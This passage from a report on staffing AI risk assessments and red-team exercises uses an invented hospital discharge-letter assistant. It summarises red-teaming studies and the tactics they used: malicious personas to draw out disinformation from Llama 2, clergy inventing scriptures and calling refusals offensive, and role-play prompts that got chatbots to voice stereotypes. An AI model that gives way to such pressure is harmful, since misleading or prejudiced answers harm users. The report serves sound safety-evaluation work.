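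The hospital could start with six members. The technical experts would be an engineer from the supplier, a tester with no stake in the product and a security specialist from the hospital's IT department. The practitioners would be a junior doctor who signs letters at night, a ward nurse and a GP who receives the letters. A facilitator from outside both groups would run the process, and a patient representative would help decide what counts as harm.

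The work would go in this order:

1. **Private lists.** All six members receive the same short description of the tool and the same question, and write down hazards alone for an hour. The facilitator collects the lists before anyone sees the supplier's own risk register.
2. **Merging.** The facilitator combines entries that have the same cause and the same consequence, and notes which group each came from. One person from each group checks the result. "Nobody reads the draft" and "the doctor reads it but can't see the original notes" may look like duplicates, but they need different safeguards.
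3. **Checking.** Members look for evidence. The tester can run 50 long records through the tool to see whether it drops allergies, and the GP can ask the practice's staff how they copy allergies from a letter. The panel removes an entry only if someone who knows that part of the work agrees. Entries that nobody can settle stay on the register as unresolved.
4. **Discussion.** Members explain what they know before they give opinions, and the chair introduces each person's expertise, to limit anchoring and status deference.
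5. **Private ratings.** Everyone estimates likelihood for all the hazards first and severity afterwards, with a reason for each answer.
6. **Aggregation.** The facilitator asks about unusual answers, then combines the rest and records how far apart they were.

Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, but not the whole sequence. The case for private lists is strong, but the rule about who may remove an entry is based on reasoning rather than an experiment.

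### Letting different people answer different questions

A rating such as "likelihood: 3 out of 5" mixes several judgments, and no single member is well placed to make all of them. The panel can split a hazard into the steps that lead to harm and ask the people who know each step. If *N* is the number of letters a year, the expected number of patients harmed by a missing allergy is:

harm = *N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

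Here *p*₁ is the chance that the tool omits a recorded allergy, *p*₂ is the chance that the doctor signs without noticing the omission, and *p*₃ is the chance that the patient then receives the drug and has a serious reaction. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Question | Who answers | Answer | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many letters does the hospital send a year? | Hospital records | 20,000 | 20,000 letters |
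| How often does the tool omit an allergy? | Technical experts, from tests | 1% | 200 letters |
| How often does the doctor miss the omission? | Doctor and nurse | 40% | 80 letters |
| How often does the omission then harm the patient? | GP and doctor | 5% | 4 patients |

If the engineers had answered the third question themselves and assumed that doctors catch 95% of omissions, the panel would have estimated that only ten faulty letters would go out and that one patient would be harmed every two years. That estimate would have understated the harm by a factor of eight, even though the panel had made no mistake about the software.

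Each answer must account for the earlier steps. Suppose the tool omits allergies mainly when records are very long, and tired doctors skim those records most. *p*₂ should then be how often doctors miss an omission in a very long record, which may be well above 40%. The doctor can't estimate this until the engineer has explained when the tool fails, which is one reason to hold the discussion before the ratings.

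Splitting the question can also explain a disagreement. Suppose the doctor puts *p*₂ at 30% and the nurse puts it at 70%. The facilitator asks why and learns that the doctor was thinking of the day shift and the nurse of the night shift. If doctors sign a quarter of the letters at night, the right estimate is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 70%, or 40%, rather than the simple average of 50%. The register should also show the two figures separately, because the hospital may need a safeguard only at night.

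People who know a job well can still make poor estimates, as the physicians did when they misjudged how much time they saved, so the hospital should use data where it has them. The software's logs may record how long each draft stayed open before the doctor signed it, and a draft open for four seconds probably went unread. The practitioners' main contribution may then be to suggest checking the logs.

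### Which group to add

A hospital that already has a technical panel may have money for only one more group. The following example, also invented, compares adding three more technical experts with adding three practitioners. The first three technical experts have listed 30 hazards, and each new group writes its list without seeing theirs.

| | Second technical trio | Practitioner trio |
|---|---|---|
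| Hazards listed | 28 | 22 |
| Already on the first trio's list | 20 | 6 |
| New hazards | 8 | 16 |
| Combined list before checking | 38 | 46 |
| New hazards that checking removes | 1 | 5 |
| New hazards that remain | 7 | 11 |

The practitioners write a shorter list and raise more false alarms, but they still add more real hazards to the first trio's list. Their lead shrinks from eight hazards to four once false alarms are removed, so a hospital that skipped this check would overestimate their contribution. False alarms on the first trio's list don't affect the comparison, because that list is the same in both cases.

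In general, if a group lists *n* hazards, of which *r* repeat the existing list and *f* are new but turn out to be false, it adds:

gain = *n* − *r* − *f*

The result depends heavily on *r*. Before checking, the two groups would tie if the practitioners repeated 14 of the first trio's hazards instead of six. Once checking removed the practitioners' five false alarms, the groups would tie at ten repeats, and the second technical trio would be the better choice from 11. If checking removed the same share of the practitioners' new hazards rather than the same number, the second technical trio would move ahead at 12 repeats. It would also overtake the practitioners if it repeated only 15 hazards instead of 20, because it would then add 12 after checking.

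That second reversal is quite possible. The example assumes that two technical trios share most of their hazards, but in Shebl's antibiotics study, two hospital teams with similar occupations shared only 34%. At that rate, the second technical trio would repeat about ten of its 28 hazards and add 18, more than the practitioners would add, even before the hazards are checked. The study may be a poor guide to how much engineers' lists overlap, but it shows that a hospital can't assume a large overlap.

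Before recruiting anyone, the hospital could roughly estimate the overlap by asking one more engineer and one GP to spend an hour listing risks, then comparing both lists with the first trio's. Two people are too few for a reliable estimate, but if the trio had already listed nearly all of the engineer's risks but few of the GP's, the hospital would have some reason to choose practitioners.

The organization should consider how serious the new entries are as well as how many there are. Seven technical hazards might include a hidden instruction that could corrupt every letter, while 11 practical ones might include several minor irritations. It should also find out who decided which entries were valid. If engineers removed five of the practitioners' entries without involving them, and two of those were real hazards, the practitioners added 13 hazards rather than 11.

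### Guided harm checklists

A checklist costs less than adding three people to the assessment. Watson's *HCI HAZOP* adapts the chemical industry's HAZOP method to human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology. It rewrites the guide words to focus on harm to people and to treat users as participants rather than sources of error. A group applies these guide words to each thing the system is supposed to do.

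Suppose the plan is that a doctor reads each draft and corrects it before signing. Standard HAZOP guide words would suggest questions like these:

- **No:** What if nobody reads the draft?
- **Part of:** What if the doctor checks the diagnosis but skips the medicines?
- **Late:** What if the correction arrives after the GP has acted on the first version?
- **Other than:** What if a colleague signs under the doctor's name?

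Guide words help engineers consider hazards they wouldn't think to ask about. An engineer who assumes that doctors read every draft would still reach the guide word "no" and have to consider what happens if a doctor doesn't read one. But the engineer might then write "unlikely", because the guide word doesn't show how often this happens on a real ward.

Watson tested the method in feasibility studies and then in two online pilot workshops, and reports that people without training could use it. *Understanding and Reducing the Negative Effects of Digitisation on Claimants’ Access* (Watson, 2023) describes the workshops, which covered two proposed changes to Universal Credit, a UK welfare benefit. One would offer claimants community help before they applied, and the other would let them invite an adviser to assist them remotely. The pilots didn't involve AI, and they tested whether the method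 was workable, not whether it found more harms than an unguided list or could replace people who knew the work.

Watson had developed those proposals after interviewing eight benefits claimants and four advisers who help people claim. The interviews produced 110 issues, including sharing documents and getting help with a claim, so the workshops started from material that already contained practitioners' knowledge. The UK's Ministry of Defence also lists the experience of operating staff on the team as an advantage of traditional HAZOP. A hospital should therefore give its panel the guide words after the private lists, and should still include the nurse.

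### Language models that play stakeholders

Zhou and colleagues tried a different substitute, using language models to play the people with a stake in an AI system. Their tool starts with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. A model playing each role names others whom the system affects, and the tool repeats this until it finds no new roles or reaches a limit. It then connects the roles in a network, where each simulated stakeholder receives the risks its neighbours produced and adds its own. The tool then ranks the risks, and one version prioritises those from roles that link otherwise separate groups.

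The first test used a companion chatbot, for which 45 AI practitioners had listed 244 risks in workshops. The tool's output matched 108 of them (44%). On a five-point scale, the best version scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty than a single language model and 0.5 higher than simulated stakeholders without a network. A hospital would most want to know whether the risks that only the tool produced were real or useful, but these scores covered only risks that matched something on the practitioners' list.

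In the second test, 40 young chatbot users in 11 teams looked for risks after reading a starting list. Six teams read a list from the tool, and five read one from the AI practitioners. The teams then worked from immediate consequences to later ones.

| Average risks per team | Tool's list | Practitioners' list |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-order consequences | 8.7 | 5.2 |
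| Third-order consequences | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Total | 21.1 | 15.6 |

The tool seems to have helped people think further ahead, though 11 teams is a small sample. The test counted and categorised the risks but didn't check how many were genuine. It also compared two starting lists rather than comparing simulated stakeholders with real ones. Zhou and colleagues note that no mental health clinicians or social workers took part. They also warn organisations not to give auditors or regulators simulated output in place of evidence from real stakeholders.

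*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops with 54 people, some with AI assistance and some without. The assistance improved the quality of assessments of a companion chatbot, but brought little improvement for a system that allocates kidneys for transplant. Govers and colleagues suggest that AI may help less where a task needs deep expertise, which gives a hospital more reason for caution. This study and the one by Zhou and colleagues aren't independent, because Zhou and colleagues took their 244 risks from this workshop research.

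Better models may close some of that gap because they have more medical knowledge, but they still lack facts that nobody has written down. A model's training data may include the fact that hospital staff sometimes share logins, but someone has to supply the fact that the night shift on a particular ward does so.

Simulated stakeholders are more useful for finding gaps in a panel. Govers and colleagues advise that AI should offer hints rather than solutions early on, and only when people get stuck. The hospital should therefore run the tool after panel members have written their own lists. In the chatbot test, a simulated clinical pharmacist raised the risk that the chatbot would misinterpret medication instructions. If the same role kept producing plausible hazards for the discharge assistant, that would be a good reason to invite one of the hospital's own pharmacists to join the panel.

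## Staffing a red-team exercise

Participants in a red-team exercise have to make a failure happen, whereas people writing a risk assessment can list failures that nobody has ever seen. Red-teamers must get a faulty answer out of the model, recognise that it would do harm and find out what triggers it, and one person rarely has all these skills.

Suppose a GP testing the discharge assistant notices that a letter tells a patient to keep taking a blood thinner that the ward had stopped. She knows this could cause a serious bleed, but not why the tool did it. An engineer can change one thing at a time, such as the length of the record or the position of the stop order, until they find that the tool overlooks orders in the pharmacist's notes. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar division of labour, with technical teams investigating a model's weaknesses and policy experts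 looking for conflicts with regulation.

The engineer also has to repeat each test and count how often the fault appears, because the model's answers vary from run to run. If a fault appears in a share *p* of runs, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Suppose the blood thinner fault appears in 30% of runs. One clean run after an attempted repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired tool would also produce a clean run 70% of the time. Ten clean runs in a row are stronger evidence, because the unrepaired tool would produce them only about 3% of the time. The GP doesn't need to be present for these reruns.

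### Imitating an attacker or an ordinary user

Testers can imitate someone who wants to misuse a system or someone who uses it in good faith. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and visits to three public events, and reports that people in the field call both "attacks". A hospital that advertises for attackers will probably get security specialists and may never test how the system works on an ordinary night shift.

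The Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* describes how 40 postgraduates in health and climate science tested Meta's Llama 2 in October 2023. Each played two of four characters. Three spread falsehoods for profit, attention or a political agenda, while a "Good Samaritan" did so by accident. In about two hours the students submitted more than 260 answers, and they got false content from the model more easily when they played the malicious characters. The comparison is rough because each character had its own tasks and the organisers' staff graded the answers quickly.

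The well-meaning role is no less useful despite its lower success rate. In one answer, Llama 2 wrote that there was no such thing as long Covid, and a patient could get that answer without trying to trick the model. Practitioners probably add most when they imitate ordinary use, because they know what staff ask for and which shortcuts staff take.

Practitioners can also help imitate attackers from within their own setting. *Red teaming with faith leaders* (Lutz and Weyl, 2026) describes a workshop where clergy worried that an abusive husband might ask a chatbot for a religious ruling that justified controlling his wife. Similarly, a nurse might think of a colleague who alters a record to hide a mistake and then has the assistant write the letter.

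### What official texts say about membership

NIST's 2024 generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1, describes four kinds of red team: members of the public, experts in a field or setting, a combination of the two, and people working together with generative AI. In a combined team, experts might check or correct the public's prompts. NIST gives medicine as an example of relevant expertise, so a nurse could count as an expert. The profile is voluntary and sets no quota for any group.

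The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluation teams to "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge of the systemic risk", according to the English text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Suggested qualifications include a PhD, recognised publications, the design of a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in a directly relevant field.

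Work experience could therefore qualify some practitioners, but probably not a ward nurse. The four risks the code specifies are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Someone who has defended a hospital's network for three years has experience directly relevant to cyberattacks, but a nurse's knowledge of discharge letters has little to do with any of the four.

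The code sets stricter requirements for outside evaluators, who need significant expertise in the risk, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, security procedures, and an agreement to protect confidential information. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises these as technical expertise plus security and confidentiality protocols, omitting expertise in the risk. The code doesn't specify whether one person must have both risk expertise and technical skill or an organisation can combine people who each have one. A developer may go without outside evaluators if its model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified.

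These rules don't bind hospitals. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The people who led the drafting assumed there would be about five to 15 such companies. The code is still a useful comparison, because it suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while the clinicians in the workshop before the machine learning conference had about two hours.

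US guidance differs on whether a company's own staff can be a red team. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines AI red-teaming as a third-party evaluation. A test by a supplier's engineers wouldn't count under that definition, even if nurses took part.

### Whom developers recruit

The descriptions of developers' red teams cited here reveal little about frontline practitioners, because they don't distinguish people who work where a model will be used from academics who study the subject. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts, according to Gillespie and colleagues. Most came from cybersecurity or from "trust and safety", which deals with harmful online content. Anthropic and Microsoft encourage their red teams to consult specialists about particular harms, and Google calls its red team "ethical hackers". Microsoft writes that its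 red teams and those at other companies increasingly work with outside experts, and gives the workshop with clergy as an example.

Some exercises recruit far more widely. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, over 2,000 volunteers tested large language models, including novices and children with no programming knowledge. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a public exercise whose organisers wanted to address criticism that in-house teams miss harms because they lack diversity or rely on the developer's own categories of harm. A large crowd may help with both problems, but it may still include nobody who has worked on a hospital ward.

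### Choosing practitioners

Lutz and Weyl chose clergy because many people in a crisis go to a faith leader rather than a psychologist. More generally, good choices are practitioners whom people would otherwise ask for the help the system offers, and those who deal with the consequences when it goes wrong.

The one-day workshop at Microsoft Research brought together four Jewish, three Muslim and four Christian leaders from the Seattle area. After a short lecture on language models, they tested GPT-5, first individually and then in three multifaith teams. They entered 738 prompts covering 126 scenarios.

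The organisers had suggested sorting scenarios into benign and malicious. The faith leaders found this too simple, and some struggled at first to think of malicious requests. Instead, they drew on people they knew or could imagine, such as a believer who is sincere but unwell. Some of their methods resembled those of professional red teams, although nobody had taught them a list of tactics. For example, they invented scriptures to see whether ChatGPT would accept them, and told it that its refusals were offensive.

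In one team with members from several religious traditions, ChatGPT would pray for the priest but not for the rabbi. A single tester could have missed this fault, because neither answer looks wrong on its own. A hospital could run a similar test by having a nurse, a junior doctor and a GP enter the same request in their own words.

Lutz and Weyl then wrote 671 prompts based on the workshop and ran them on an older model, GPT-4o. Microsoft's standard content filter, which scores hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, found some sign of harm in only 89 cases (13%). It gave a score of zero to cases in which a user claimed to hear Jesus's voice and to one about running up credit card debt to prepare for the end of the world.

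This result shows that the filter wasn't designed to find some of the problems that worried the clergy. It doesn't mean the filter missed 87% of harmful answers, because many prompts were ordinary questions about religion, some answers were probably fine, and the clergy didn't judge all 671. Lutz and Weyl turned four of the clergy's concerns into automatic tests and found, for instance, that GPT-4o directed users to human help in only 22.7% of its answers. A researcher checked 120 of the automatic scores, but the clergy didn't, so the tests may not match their judgment.

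The workshop had no team of engineers for comparison, so it can't show how many of these problems only clergy would have found. All the participants had used ChatGPT or a similar tool at least once. A hospital that accepts only enthusiastic volunteers will likewise miss colleagues who avoid the software, possibly for good reasons.

### What happens when everyone is a computer scientist

Many red teams reuse datasets of prompts instead of writing their own, and those datasets reflect someone's decisions about what counts as harm. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such datasets. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts from other fields.

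Twenty of the 22 interviewees treated red-teaming as a search through a vast number of possible prompts, and measured success by how many attacks worked and how varied they were. The other two treated it as a classification task, in which a system must recognise offensive or contradictory text. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the search approach to training in reinforcement learning and the classification approach to training in language processing. This explanation fits their own figures poorly, because 14 interviewees described themselves as specialists in language models or language processing, and at least 12 of them must have taken the search approach.

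The study gives better evidence of how a narrow group's choices spread. One interviewee selected mostly prompts about illegal acts because they seemed the most important and straightforward. Another, building a dataset about stigma, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. Anyone who reuses these datasets also adopts those choices. One popular dataset lists more than 100 harmful actions, but an interviewee found that most were rewordings of the same few. A team can therefore cover every category in a dataset and still miss many of the real hazards.

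Some interviewees wanted outside help. One pointed out that a machine can't reliably judge whether instructions for making poison gas would work, and that this takes a professional. The interviewees included no nurses or teachers, so the study can't show how they would have designed a dataset. It also provides little evidence about practice inside companies, because only three of the 16 industry researchers invited agreed to take part.

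### Pairs, separate teams or judges

Once a hospital has found its practitioners, it has to decide how they will work with the technical experts. In the two clinical exercises, they sat together. This lets an engineer reword a request as soon as a nurse objects to the answer, and the nurse can then say whether the new answer is better. But neither exercise included any other kind of team, so they can't show that sitting together works best. Sitting together also takes two people's time for each prompt, and the nurse may defer to the engineer about what is worth pursuing.

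Separate teams avoid that pressure, and the brainstorming research supports letting people work separately before they pool their results. But practitioners then have to provoke failures without technical help. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can learn to do this quickly. Its 20 participants were students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, a group that many South Koreans look down on. They had experienced the stereotype but weren't frontline practitioners.

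After 20 minutes of training, participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express the prejudice, using sample prompts as a guide. Most struggled until their first success and then improved rapidly. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. The tutor asked the chatbot to imagine one of these parents interviewing a graduate of a regional university and then mocking the graduate to a friend. Participants rated their own attempts, judging 52 of the 82 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. No technical team attempted the same task.

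Practitioners can also leave the prompting to software and only judge the answers. This makes sense when there are too many answers to read. One of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees had helped run a competition that produced over two million chats. The STAR results also offer some support for this approach, since belonging to the targeted group affected how people judged answers but not how well they attacked the model.

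A filter may keep judges from seeing answers they should review. If the clergy had read only the answers that Microsoft's filter flagged, they would have missed the other 582, including answers to people who thought they heard Jesus. A hospital that uses a filter should therefore also give its nurses a random sample of unflagged answers. Even then, the nurses can't judge answers to requests that nobody thought to make.

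None of these studies compared the arrangements directly. For the discharge assistant, a reasonable compromise would be for the two groups to work separately at first, with practitioners making ordinary requests and technical experts attacking the tool. Both groups would then judge all the answers privately. Finally, they would form pairs to work out what triggers the most serious failures. This proposal follows the evidence on private answers but hasn't been tested.

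### Pay, distress and access

Outside experts aren't always paid. Gillespie and colleagues write that AI companies may reward them with prestige, free use of a model or job opportunities. Lutz and Weyl gave the clergy meals but no pay, partly because many faith leaders can't accept it. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. A hospital that pays nothing will get people who can spare a day. To include a nurse, it may have to pay both for her time and for someone to cover her shift.

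The work can also be upsetting. Kim and colleagues measured participants' feelings before and after the 45-minute task. Distress and negative emotions each rose by about one standard deviation of the individual changes. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, although their personal self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Yet 14 said the session was too short, and many felt they were protecting others.

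The study had no comparison group, so some of the change could have come from answering questions about discrimination. But the researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so an unscreened group might have suffered more. Nobody reported lasting distress.

Kim and colleagues warned applicants about offensive content, let them stop at any time with full pay, assigned trained staff to watch for distress, and provided a break, a debriefing and details of free counselling. Everyone received the same protection, so the study can't show which parts helped. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues suggest borrowing further safeguards from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, whose jobs make similar demands. Testing discharge letters will usually be less distressing than testing a chatbot's answers about suicide, but a nurse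 who reads an invented account of a fatal error may remember a real one. Company employees may find it hard to refuse such work, so someone other than a manager should ask for volunteers.

The access participants need depends on their role. Under the EU code, developers should give evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, with proper security in place. A specialist in weapons or cyberattacks may need that version. A nurse who simulates ordinary use needs the product as staff will see it, with invented patient records, so she can usually take part without seeing anything dangerous.

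### What to record

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) left open the question of how a team should document its findings. Kim and colleagues offer a good model. Each participant logged every attempt, including the failures, with the full conversation, a harm rating, the reason for the rating and the passage that decided it. Participants could also mark an answer as too ambiguous to judge. In the faith leaders' workshop, by contrast, teams logged results together, and Lutz and Weyl didn't attribute comments, to protect people who all worked in the same city. A hospital can keep individual logs and still protect testers' identities by giving each tester a code that shows their group but not their name.

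The log should also show who wrote each prompt, who changed it, who first objected to the answer and how often the fault recurred. Suppose the hospital confirms 40 failures, and its log gives this invented breakdown:

| | Practitioner objected first | Technical expert objected first |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner wrote the prompt | 12 | 3 |
| Technical expert wrote the prompt | 10 | 15 |

Counting failures by who wrote the prompt would attribute 15 to practitioners. It would leave out ten that an engineer provoked but a practitioner was the first to recognize as harmful. The engineers might have noticed some of those ten a minute later, though, so being first doesn't prove that a practitioner was necessary.

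If both groups rate all the answers privately before discussing them, the hospital can see which failures only the practitioners recognised. For example, if the engineers recognise six of the ten harmful answers, only the other four depended on a practitioner. The hospital can then work out what each group added in the same way as for a risk assessment, after removing repeats and false alarms. NIST (2025) likewise collected both expert annotators' judgments and testers' impressions in a pilot evaluation before combining them. The original ratings should stay in the log after the team agrees on a verdict, because the verdict won't show who would have missed the failure.
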